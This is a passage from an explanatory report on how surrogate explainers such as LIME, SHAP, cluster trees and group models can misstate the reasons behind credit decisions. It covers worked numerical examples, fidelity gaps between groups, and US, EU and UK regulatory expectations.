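On two sets of film ratings, co-hoc training raised fidelity substantially, by 0.09 and 0.06, while accuracy changed by less than 0.005. When Acun and Nasraoui also adjusted the explainer to each credit applicant's nearest neighbours, it matched the black box's output for 83% of applicants, compared with 61% for LIME.

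Joint training differs from fitting a surrogate afterwards because it makes the black box itself more like its explanation. Rudin's argument that a perfect explainer would make the black box unnecessary also applies here. On the credit data, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.762 when trained alone, only 0.012 below the co-hoc black box. Acun and Nasraoui report that joint training can make the explainer up to 3% more accurate, which would make it easier still for a bank to decide loans with the regression instead of the black box.

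Their results don't show that the two models share reasons, because every measure of fidelity they use compares outputs. If missed payments and high balances always went together in the training data, a black box that used only payments would agree perfectly with an explainer that used only balances. The disagreement term would then be zero and wouldn't push the models towards the same reasons. If some cases had one without the other, those cases would push the models towards the same rule, so joint training might well help. How much it helped would depend on the number of such cases and the size of λ.

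Acun and Nasraoui's ranking of reasons is also a problem because it leaves out the applicant's own value for each input. They multiply the explainer's weight for an input by how much that input varies across the whole dataset. If missed payments matter a lot among similar applicants, they could top the list for someone who has never missed one. Acun and Nasraoui could check the reasons directly by changing one input at a time in both models and seeing whether the outputs move together, but they report no such test.

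## Whether an explanation fitted to a group holds for a single decision

Acun and Nasraoui's ranking can give an applicant a reason that doesn't apply to her, because it partly describes other people. Every surrogate carries some of this risk, because an analyst can't fit a model to one case, just as one point can't determine a line. The analyst needs other cases, real or invented, and the explanation depends on which ones the analyst uses.

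### How LIME explains one decision

LIME uses invented cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single output of any classifier without looking inside. To explain the loan refusal, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application and change some of the facts in each copy at random.
2. Run every copy through the primary model and record its score.
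3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. Read off the coefficients, which become the reasons.

The original version of LIME deletes words from a document or greys out patches of an image instead of changing numbers. Each coefficient shows how much the presence of a word or patch contributed to the prediction.

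The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the primary model's output for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the weight as

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the copy z and the real case x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. The method also limits how many inputs the linear model can use, so that the reader gets a short list. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

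In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation only had to suggest where to look to be useful, because the researchers could confirm the fault by counting words in the training data.

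Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain everything. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches will reveal this, because the colour covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the reader.

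### How the width of the neighbourhood changes the answer

The analyst has to choose σ, and the choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose the applicant asks for a three-year loan and the analyst changes only its length. The primary model produces the scores below.

| Length of loan in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model's score | 700 | 690 | 695 | 700 | 680 |
| Weight if σ is 1 year | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
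| Weight if σ is 3 years | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

With the narrow neighbourhood, the best-fitting line rises by 3.3 points for each extra year, so the explanation is that a longer loan would help. With the wide one, the line falls by 2.4 points a year, and a longer loan appears to hurt. Both lines are correct for the neighbourhoods the analyst chose. But the applicant wants to know whether to ask for four years, and the primary model's score for a four-year loan is enough to decide that.

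An analyst could at least warn the reader by reporting how well the lines fit. The weighted R² is 0.43 for the narrow neighbourhood and 0.21 for the wide one, so neither line describes the scores well. The analyst could also repeat the calculation with several neighbourhood widths and report a reason only if its sign stays the same.

With more than one input, the analyst must also decide how to measure distance, for instance whether $1,000 of debt is as big a change as a year in a job. The explanation also varies with the random copies used to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this variation, since distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that people should not overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. A very narrow neighbourhood increases the random variation, because only a few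 copies then have much influence on the line.

### One simple model for each cluster

A bank might prefer explanations it can read and test before it sends any letters. LIME fits a new model for every applicant, so the bank would have thousands to check. Cluster methods fit far fewer models and use real applicants instead of invented ones.

K-LIME, a variant of LIME from the software company H2O.ai, sorts the training data into clusters of similar cases and fits one linear model to the black box's outputs in each cluster. The applicant's own facts affect which reasons come first, but everyone in her cluster shares the same coefficients.

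Other methods use shallow decision trees. *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that divides the training data into many small clusters and trains a tree on each. The tree from the cluster closest to a new applicant then explains the decision on her application. A tree can contain a rule such as "if the credit history is short, a second card helps", which a simple linear model can't express. But shallow trees can be too simple to match the black box. The researchers report that a rival method, which extracts a single tree from a pruned version of the black box, has higher fidelity but needs deeper trees.

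Their own method groups people by how the black box treats them. They use SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to the output for each person in the training data, then group people and inputs at the same time, so that people in a cluster tend to share the same important inputs. For each cluster, they train one tree on the black box's outputs, using only the inputs that matter enough in that cluster. They report that the trees' fidelity is competitive with that of the two older methods and that their explanations are shorter.

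This should produce more relevant clusters than grouping people who have similar applications. However, the grouping uses the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. An applicant whose second card counted heavily in her favour could end up in the same cluster as people whose second cards counted heavily against them. The tree can still separate them if it includes the fact that made the card help her and hurt the others.

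Pensa and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers complain of discrimination. The company uses the trees to look for suspicious rules, and could have done so before it introduced the model. Approximate trees suit this purpose, since the insurer can test any suspicious rule on the black box. Finding no suspicious rules would be weaker evidence, because Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment showed that a surrogate that looks faithful can leave out race entirely. The researchers also mention that the insurer could train the trees on the true outcomes instead of the black box's outputs. The trees would then describe who has accidents, so the insurer should not present them as reasons for its premiums.

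### Averages over a cohort

Another way to explain a group is to calculate an explanation for each member and average them. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the result a *cohort explanation* in *CohEx*. In their example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. Age matters more overall, so a single ranking would put it first for every patient. They then divide the patients into three cohorts and count a fact as important if a small change in it would reverse the prediction. Both facts matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with few, and neither matters much for older patients.

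To measure how well an explanation suits a cohort, they calculate

(1/N) × Σ ‖ω(x) − e‖²

where e is the cohort's explanation, ω(x) is the explanation calculated for member x, and N is the number of members. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of importances. A low figure means that most members' own explanations are close to the shared one.

Meng and colleagues also point out that if two models treat everyone in a cohort identically but treat people outside it differently, their explanations for the cohort should be the same, but usually aren't. LIME invents cases that may fall outside the cohort, and SHAP compares each person with a background dataset, so the model's behaviour outside the cohort affects the explanations. Meng and colleagues' method, CohEx, recalculates each member's explanation using only data from the cohort, regroups people by the new explanations,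 and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

This makes the explanation more relevant to the cohort but limits what the applicant can do with it. If she pays off most of her debt, she may move into a different cohort, where debt affects the score differently or not at all. An explanation that covers only her present cohort gives her no reliable information about the score she would get then.

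### Explaining a decision with a past case

A cluster can also supply a representative past case instead of coefficients, as in the explainer that Muralidharan and colleagues describe. In a related arrangement, which the computer scientists Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane call *twin systems*, a neural network makes the prediction and a second system explains it by retrieving similar past cases. The second system takes its weights from the network, so two cases count as similar if they match on the facts that affect the network's prediction.

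A past case can be easier to grasp than a list of coefficients, and all the facts in it are true. But the applicant has to work out which of the shared facts mattered. If the file she sees belongs to someone with two credit cards and several missed payments, she can't tell whether the cards had anything to do with the refusal. A representative case is also likely to come from the majority of its group. If 95% of a group have long credit histories, an applicant with a short one will probably see the file of someone the model treats differently.

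### Group models that make the decision

All the explainers above leave the decision to the black box, so the reasons they give can differ from the ones it used. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, avoid this by having the group's model make the decision. Their method, GROUX, divides the training data into clusters and trains a logistic regression on the true outcomes in each. GROUX assigns a new applicant to the cluster with the nearest centre, and that cluster's regression produces both the prediction and the explanation. If the regression deducts points for a second card, the second card did count against her in the decision.

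The explanation is still incomplete without the reason she was in that cluster. Two almost identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get different formulas, and GROUX doesn't describe its clusters in words. The bank can calculate which centre is closest, but the applicant would not learn much from "your application resembled group 17". Some related methods define each group by a readable rule, which would be easier to put in a letter.

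GROUX's other drawback is its predictive performance. Setzu and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets, including COMPAS and the home equity loans from the FICO competition. It generally predicted less well than other interpretable models that cover everyone, although it could beat them after careful tuning. Using more groups raised the average AUC of the group models from 0.784 with about three groups to 0.891 with about 58, but someone would then have to read and maintain about 58 regressions.

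A decision system based on past cases can remove the gap in the same way. If the bank approved or refused each applicant according to the outcomes of the five past cases most similar to hers, those five cases would be the actual basis of the decision, and the bank could show them to her with the names removed.

### An example with a second credit card

When the model fitted to a group doesn't make the decision, its good fit to the group can hide a serious error about some members. Suppose a cluster contains 200 applicants, 190 with long credit histories and 10 with short ones, and half of each subset has a second credit card. The primary model gives 700 points to everyone without a second card. A second card lowers the score by 10 points for people with long histories and raises it by 2 for people with short ones.

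The analyst fits a linear model to this cluster, with the second card as its only input.

| | Applicants | Primary model's score | Explainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, no second card | 95 | 700 | 700 |
| Long history, second card | 95 | 690 | 690.6 |
| Short history, no second card | 5 | 700 | 700 |
| Short history, second card | 5 | 702 | 690.6 |

The average score of the 100 people with a second card is (95 × 690 + 5 × 702) / 100, or 690.6. The average without one is 700, so the fitted effect of a second card is −9.4 points. The explainer's squared errors add up to 684, while the squared differences between the scores and their overall average add up to 5,102. R² is therefore 1 − 684 / 5,102, or 0.87.

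If the pass mark is 705, the bank refuses all 200 applicants. In its letters, the bank tells the 100 people with a second card that the card counted against them. This is true for 95 of them. The card raised the scores of the other five, and closing it would lower their scores by two points.

The explainer also refuses all 200, so its fidelity on decisions is 100%, even among refused applicants, where the bank most needs it. The errors are all for people with short histories, who are often young, so comparing R² or average error between groups could reveal a problem that fidelity on decisions doesn't.

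Adding the length of credit history as a second input does not correct the sign. R² rises to 0.93, but the coefficient for the card is still −9.4, because an ordinary linear model gives the card the same effect for everyone. The analyst would have to add a term for the combination of card and history, use a tree, or put the ten people in a separate cluster.

Averaging individual explanations gives the same answer. The effect of a second card is −10 for 190 people and +2 for the 10 with short histories, so the average is −9.4. The measure that Meng and colleagues use would be 6.84 for the whole cluster, but about 130 for each of the ten and 0.36 for each of the others. A method that searches for better clusters might separate the ten, or it might leave them where they are, because such methods penalise extra clusters and the ten have little influence on the average.

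### Checks for a single applicant

The easiest check is to compare the explainer's output with the primary model's output for the same applicant. For the five people with short histories and a second card, the explainer is off by 11.4 points, compared with 0.6 for people with long histories and a second card. A bank that withheld any explanation with an error above 5 points would withhold the explanations for all five people with short histories.

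This check misses the other five people with short histories. They have no second card, and the explainer's score for them is exactly right. But an explainer can match the output for an applicant and still be wrong about the effect of every change she might make. Suppose the pass mark is 701 instead of 705. The bank refuses these five at 700 points, and a second card would raise them to 702 and get them the loan. The explainer would predict that a second card would lower their scores by 9.4 points.

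The bank can also check how far the applicant is from the centre of her cluster, since an explanation fitted mainly to people near the centre may not suit someone far from it. The ten people will stand out if the analyst measures distance by length of credit history alone, but they may not if the measure includes hundreds of inputs. Suppose the model has 300 unrelated inputs, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within the cluster. A typical member is then about 17.3 units from the centre, and someone typical except for a credit history three standard deviations shorter than average is about 17.5 units away. This difference is much smaller than the normal variation between members, so distance works better as a warning about unusual people than as evidence that an explanation fits.

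APE, a method that Setzu and colleagues describe, tests the neighbourhood more directly. It finds a nearby case that the black box decides differently, then tests whether a straight boundary can separate the two outcomes around that case. APE gives a linear explanation if one can, and a rule otherwise. This would expose a sharply curved boundary near the applicant, although it samples only some of the cases around her.

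The most informative check is to change only the fact in question and run the primary model again. Here, the bank adds a second card to an application or removes it. For all ten people with short histories, the score changes by 2 points in the opposite direction from the explainer's prediction. The check needs no cluster, distance or assumption about the shape of the model. It can still mislead if the altered application is unlike any real one, or if another fact is enough to cause a refusal.

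A bank that can query the primary model directly hardly needs an explainer to test single facts. Trying one change to each of 300 inputs takes about 300 queries, far fewer than the 5,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used for one LIME explanation. But 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, and each input can have many alternative values, so an explainer can help by suggesting which combinations to try. The bank can then include in the letter only the reasons that queries to the primary model have confirmed for that applicant.

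### What American law requires

United States credit rules allow lenders to use a group as a benchmark. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit scoring system to choose its reasons for denying credit. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. For example, if people who just passed average 55 points for payment history and 40 for income, an applicant who gets 15 and 30 is 40 points below average on payment history and 10 below on income, so payment history is the first reason.

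This comparison uses the points the applicant received from the system that refused her. A cluster explainer replaces them with points from a model that took no part in the decision. Those points may not reflect the factors the system actually scored, and the commentary allows only those factors as reasons.

When a score is a plain sum of points, SHAP can give the same result as the commentary's second method, because each factor's contribution is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average. A black box whose inputs interact has no separate points for each factor. The commentary accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't explain what counts as similar for such a model.

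The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So a letter could mention "number of credit cards" without saying whether the applicant had too many or too few. The five people in the example with short histories and a second card would still have a complaint. The model scored the card, but the card helped them, so it can't have been a principal reason for refusing them.

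Pensa and colleagues write that decision paths "perfectly comply with legal transparency requirements". This may be true when the tree itself makes the decision. A path through a surrogate tree is just as easy to read, but it complies with the American rule only if its conditions are also the reasons for the black box's decision.

The CFPB's Circular 2022-03, whose endnote required lenders to be able to validate such approximations, also said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It said the letters are meant to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a mistake. A factor with the wrong sign defeats the last two aims, even though the commentary lets the lender omit the direction.

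The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the agency appears not to have reinstated the circular by December 2026. It gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies and cutting back its own enforcement. The notice also says that the agency's guidance had often been inconsistent with the statutes it interpreted, but it doesn't single out this circular.

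The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give specific reasons.

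A bank that takes its reasons from a surrogate therefore still needs a way to know whether they are accurate for the person who receives the letter, and an R² for her cluster doesn't establish that. The withdrawal makes it less likely that the CFPB will check.

### What European and British regulators expect

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's highest court considered what a company must tell someone after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after such an assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

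The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

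This suggestion closely resembles the what-if check. A company can run the check on the primary model and report the answer in a sentence, so the customer doesn't have to read a formula. Estimating the answer from a surrogate would be risky. In the credit-card example, the surrogate predicts a fall of 9.4 points for someone with a short history, when the primary model would produce a rise of 2. The court didn't rule on surrogates, but its words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that describes only what usually happens to similar people.

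The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives more detailed advice about explainers in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it published with the Alan Turing Institute, a data science and AI research body. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The ICO consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions in spring 2026 and is also preparing a statutory code. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the code is not expected to take effect until 2027. The older guidance is still the more specific source on second models.

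The ICO says that "supplementary" explanation tools, including LIME, SHAP and surrogates, are often imperfect approximations, and that relying on them too much may be misleading. It says organisations should tell their staff and the people affected that these tools don't give a full picture of the black box. For data about people's behaviour or social circumstances, it advises prioritising interpretable models. It also says that financial services standards largely require fully transparent systems for credit and loan decisions. It found that some banks and insurers use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and a black box internally, for example to find useful combinations of inputs.

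For organisations that use a black box, the ICO suggests fidelity as a primary goal. It asks them to start with explanations of individual results, since the people affected need to understand their own decisions, and to study the whole model as well. Fidelity alone would not protect the ten people with short histories, because the explainer matches every decision in their cluster. The ICO also asks two questions that are more useful to them: whether testing has shown that a local explanation is informative rather than misleading, and whether the organisation has used what it knows about correlations and interactions to choose which alternative outcomes to explore. An analyst who followed this advice would check how the effect of a second card varies with the length of a credit history before telling anyone to close a card.

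## What data the explainer must be trained and tested on

In the second credit card example, the explainer was wrong about ten people with short credit histories. Adding more people like them to the data would not have fixed the error, because the explainer's linear formula gave the card the same effect for everyone, but it would have made the error easier to notice. An analyst can only find out whether an explainer works for a kind of case by comparing it with the primary model on such cases.

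### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a black box takes a number x and outputs x squared. A fraud model might behave roughly like this if x is how far a card payment is above or below the customer's usual spending, since both unusually large and unusually small payments can be suspicious. An analyst explains the black box with a straight line. The table shows the best line for two sets of evenly spread values of x, and how well each line matches the black box.

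| Values used to fit the line | Best line | R² on x from 0 to 1 | R² on x from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.94 | −14.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first line has a slope of 1 and looks like an excellent explainer. It implies that the output rises with x, which is false for every negative x. When x is −1, the black box outputs 1 and the line gives −1.17. (A negative R² means that the line does worse than always guessing the average.)

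The second line is flat, which also wrongly implies that x makes no difference. But its R² is 0 over the whole range from −1 to 1, so the analyst knows that it explains nothing. Diverse data exposes the failure but doesn't fix it, since a million more values from the same range would produce the same flat line.

The analyst can fix this by using a richer explainer. Two lines that meet at zero, one falling and one rising, have an R² of 0.94 over the whole range. Alternatively, the analyst can narrow the claim by keeping the first line, stating that it holds only for x between 0 and 1, and giving no explanation for negative values.

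A few unfamiliar cases in the test data may not be enough to reveal the problem. If 1% of the test cases are negative, the first line's overall R² is still 0.79, which many people would accept. The analyst would have to calculate R² separately for the negative cases to see the problem.

Eshbaugh found a milder version of this with house prices in California. A neural network learned to predict the prices, and a linear surrogate learned to imitate the network, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 for other homes in that range, but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being highly nonlinear there. R² also falls when a group's outputs are close together, even if the errors are no larger, which may explain some of the drop.

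### Differences in fidelity between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues found that an explainer can also fit one demographic group better than another. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each of four datasets, fitted explainers to another 30%, and kept 10% for the final test. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and an additive model.

Overall fidelity was above 85%, but on the income data, LIME matched the neural network's decisions 20.6 percentage points less often for one sex than for the other. The published figures imply that the group with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the people, so explanations aren't always worst for a minority. When the black box was a logistic regression, the gap was only 2.4 points. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this is because LIME's linear models suit a logistic regression better than a neural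 network.

SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions always add up to the model's output, but this doesn't show that its reasons were equally good for everyone. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep them short, SHAP also had gaps and LIME's gaps grew.

Unequal errors can also distort a check for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when a surrogate's average error differs between two groups, it misstates the gap between their approval rates by that difference. Suppose the bank's model approves 70% of men and 60% of women, while the surrogate approves 70% and 67%. The surrogate's average error is zero for men and 7 points for women, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would see a gap of 3 points instead of 10.

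The effect on people's decisions is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and found that larger gaps in fidelity led to larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. But they based the officer's responses to explanations on experiments with a different task, and they say studies of real users are still necessary.

Other studies have found similar differences. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP had lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied language models that turn SHAP's numbers into written explanations in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets and gave five language models the three most important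 factors behind each decision.

In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote that it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. This error affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men. The model correctly stated whether the most important factor counted for or against the employee for 37% of women and 70% of men.

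GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are more capable, showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, so a better explainer helped here. But when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race of law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants included a disclaimer that race had played no part, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The disclaimers used up some of the 250-word limit, and explanations for non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important factors, compared with 28% when the researchers withheld race.

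### Balanced data and robust training

Hatherley and colleagues answer the charge of biased explanations by citing *just train twice*, a method that Balagopalan and colleagues tested on LIME. The analyst fits LIME's linear model, finds the altered copies that the model gets wrong, gives them more weight and fits the model again. When the black box was the neural network, the method narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1% to 2% remained in some cases, and only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, at a lenient threshold.

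For decision trees, the researchers repeated cases from the smaller groups until all the groups were equally large. This didn't consistently narrow the gaps. On the intensive care data, it substantially widened the gap when the black box was a logistic regression.

The second-card example shows why balancing can fail. Suppose the analyst includes each of the ten people with short histories 19 times, so that as a group they count as much as the 190 people with long histories, and then refits the linear model.

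| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of a second card | −10 | +2 |
| Effect in the original explainer | −9.4 | −9.4 |
| Effect in the balanced explainer | −4 | −4 |
| Original explainer's error for people with a second card | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Balanced explainer's error for the same people | 6 | 6 |

Balancing completely removes the gap in fidelity between the groups, but the explanations can still be poor for both. The explainer still has the wrong sign for people with short histories, and it now shows less than half of the real effect for everyone else.

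In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences persist when the primary model's training data is also balanced. They applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models and scored the explanations for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. The scores differed significantly between male and female texts in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

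They then trained two of the models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". More than 80% of the comparisons still showed a difference. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity. They may be right, but the models' task was to identify the gender in each sentence, so a model could have learned to process "he" and "she" differently, which would affect the scores even if the explanation method treated both alike.

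### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simplified network still matches the original on new kinds of input. The researchers trained small language models to predict the closing brackets in strings such as "([])[]", where every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right place. They then simplified the attention mechanism, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier bracket affects the prediction.

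One simplification compressed the mechanism's numbers to as few as four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training, but often made different ones on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

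A second simplification let only the highest-scoring earlier bracket affect the prediction. The simplified version matched the original network well on new arrangements of brackets, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. People studying the simplified version would therefore have overestimated how well the network handles deeper nesting.

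Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest differences came from a component that helps repeat names from earlier in the code. The simplified models agreed with the originals on 75% of repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting produced no noticeable gap, so one test on unfamiliar data can miss a weakness that another would reveal.

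Friedman and colleagues say that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases. But a network may represent a feature only weakly even though it needs it for unusual inputs. A simplification that keeps only the strongest patterns could then discard the feature, even if the data included those inputs.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to repair an explainer after the data changes. The explainers rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called *features*. The researchers trained the explainers on familiar text, then applied them to newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements. To measure faithfulness, they removed the features the explainer ranked as most important and recorded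 how much the model's output changed.

| | Original explainer | Retrained on the new text | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.725 | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| GPT-2 Small, misleading prompts | 0.735 | 0.521 | 0.871 |

Higher scores are better, so in the second case retraining from scratch on the new text made the explainer worse. Lim and colleagues' own method keeps the existing features but realigns them with the new activations. It needs about 2,000 examples and takes less than three seconds on these models. The gain was much smaller on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the score rose from 0.572 to 0.597.

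After realignment, each feature responds to the same inputs as before, but its effect on the reconstruction may change. People therefore need to check that any names they have already given to features still fit.

### A neuron with several apparent meanings

The choice of data can also mislead people who interpret a network directly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied individual neurons in Google's language model BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly.

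The top sentences for neuron 221 from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a collection of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only the Quora questions could reasonably have called neuron 221 a song-title neuron.

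Annotators examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also examined sets of sentences for random combinations of neurons and sets chosen at random, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of those for random combinations and 14% of the random sets. Since random combinations seemed as meaningful as single neurons, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron represents the corresponding concept.

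Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly often come from the same small group, so they resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of the language, so the top sentences in another dataset come from a different group. They still found some directions in BERT's activations that tracked the same words in all four datasets. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would help to separate such directions from the illusory ones.

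### Artificial cases that could not exist

An analyst who lacks real cases can invent them, as LIME does when it alters copies of an application. But changing each fact independently can produce impossible combinations. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are 20 years old with 2 years in their job, and the other half are 50 with 20 years. If the analyst mixes ages and job lengths at random, a quarter of the invented applicants will be 20-year-olds with 20 years in their job.

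The primary model will still score these people, but nothing in its training data determined what their scores should be. The explainer then has to fit these arbitrary scores along with the sensible ones, which can change the reasons it gives to real applicants.

*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared LIME's altered copies of newsgroup posts with real posts similar to the originals. The copies often differed significantly from the real posts, and so did the black box's outputs for them. LIME's linear models matched the black box's outputs little better than chance. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020) proposes altering images in ways that take account of the correlations between their parts. It reports that this gives higher fidelity than ordinary LIME, but it doesn't cover tabular data such as a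 bank's.

Strange inputs can also distort tests of an explanation. If an analyst deletes the facts that an explanation ranks highest and the model's output changes, the change may only show that the model handles incomplete applications poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using a generative model to keep the altered cases realistic, but adds that someone must then check the generative model too.

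Realistic cases can make it hard to separate the effects of facts that usually occur together. If missed payments and high card balances nearly always go together, a realistic sample will contain few people who have only one of them, like the 50 among 1,000 applicants in the earlier example. An analyst should look for more real applicants like these before inventing any, because they help separate the effects of the two facts without giving the primary model unfamiliar inputs.

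### When both models lack the same people

The primary model and the explainer have separate training data, and gaps in each cause different problems. Suppose the bank has lent to many self-employed people, but the analyst fitted the explainer only to employees. The primary model may assess self-employed applicants well while the explainer gives them the wrong reasons. The analyst can easily fix this by running self-employed applicants through the primary model and using its outputs to test and refit the explainer, without knowing who repaid.

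Suppose the bank has never lent to recent immigrants with no local credit record, but the analyst includes some in the explainer's data. The explainer may accurately describe how the primary model scores them. But the primary model learned its rules from data on other people, and neither model's data shows whether those rules work for these immigrants. The bank would need their repayment records to find out.

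If neither dataset includes recent immigrants, the bank can't detect the gap from its own figures. The primary model's accuracy and the explainer's fidelity may both be high, because the bank measured them on other people. When a recent immigrant applies, both models will still produce an output, and the letter will look as authoritative as any other. Someone has to compare the data with the people the bank expects to serve, using a source such as a census.

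Eshbaugh's results for expensive areas show that fidelity can fail to reveal when a network is less accurate on unfamiliar data. Neither the network nor the surrogate had trained on homes in the highest-income tenth. The surrogate matched the network about as well on these homes as on familiar ones, with an R² of about 0.65 for both. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did.

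### What a developer should report

A developer should first report the explainer's coverage, meaning the kinds of cases on which someone has compared it with the primary model. A list of ranges isn't enough, because the bank's data could include people aged 20 to 65 and jobs lasting up to 40 years but hardly anyone over 60 who has just started a job. Hatherley and colleagues would tell doctors about a medical system's training data and known edge cases, and readers of explanations need the same information about the explainer.

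Fidelity should come next, reported separately for each group with the number of cases. In the 1,000-applicant example, the explainer matched 250 of the 300 refusals. The bank might break this down by group as follows (the group figures are made up).

| Refused applicants | Cases tested | Fidelity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 270 | 86% | 81% to 90% |
| Short credit history | 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
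| No credit history | 0 | Unknown | None |
| All | 300 | 83% | 79% to 87% |

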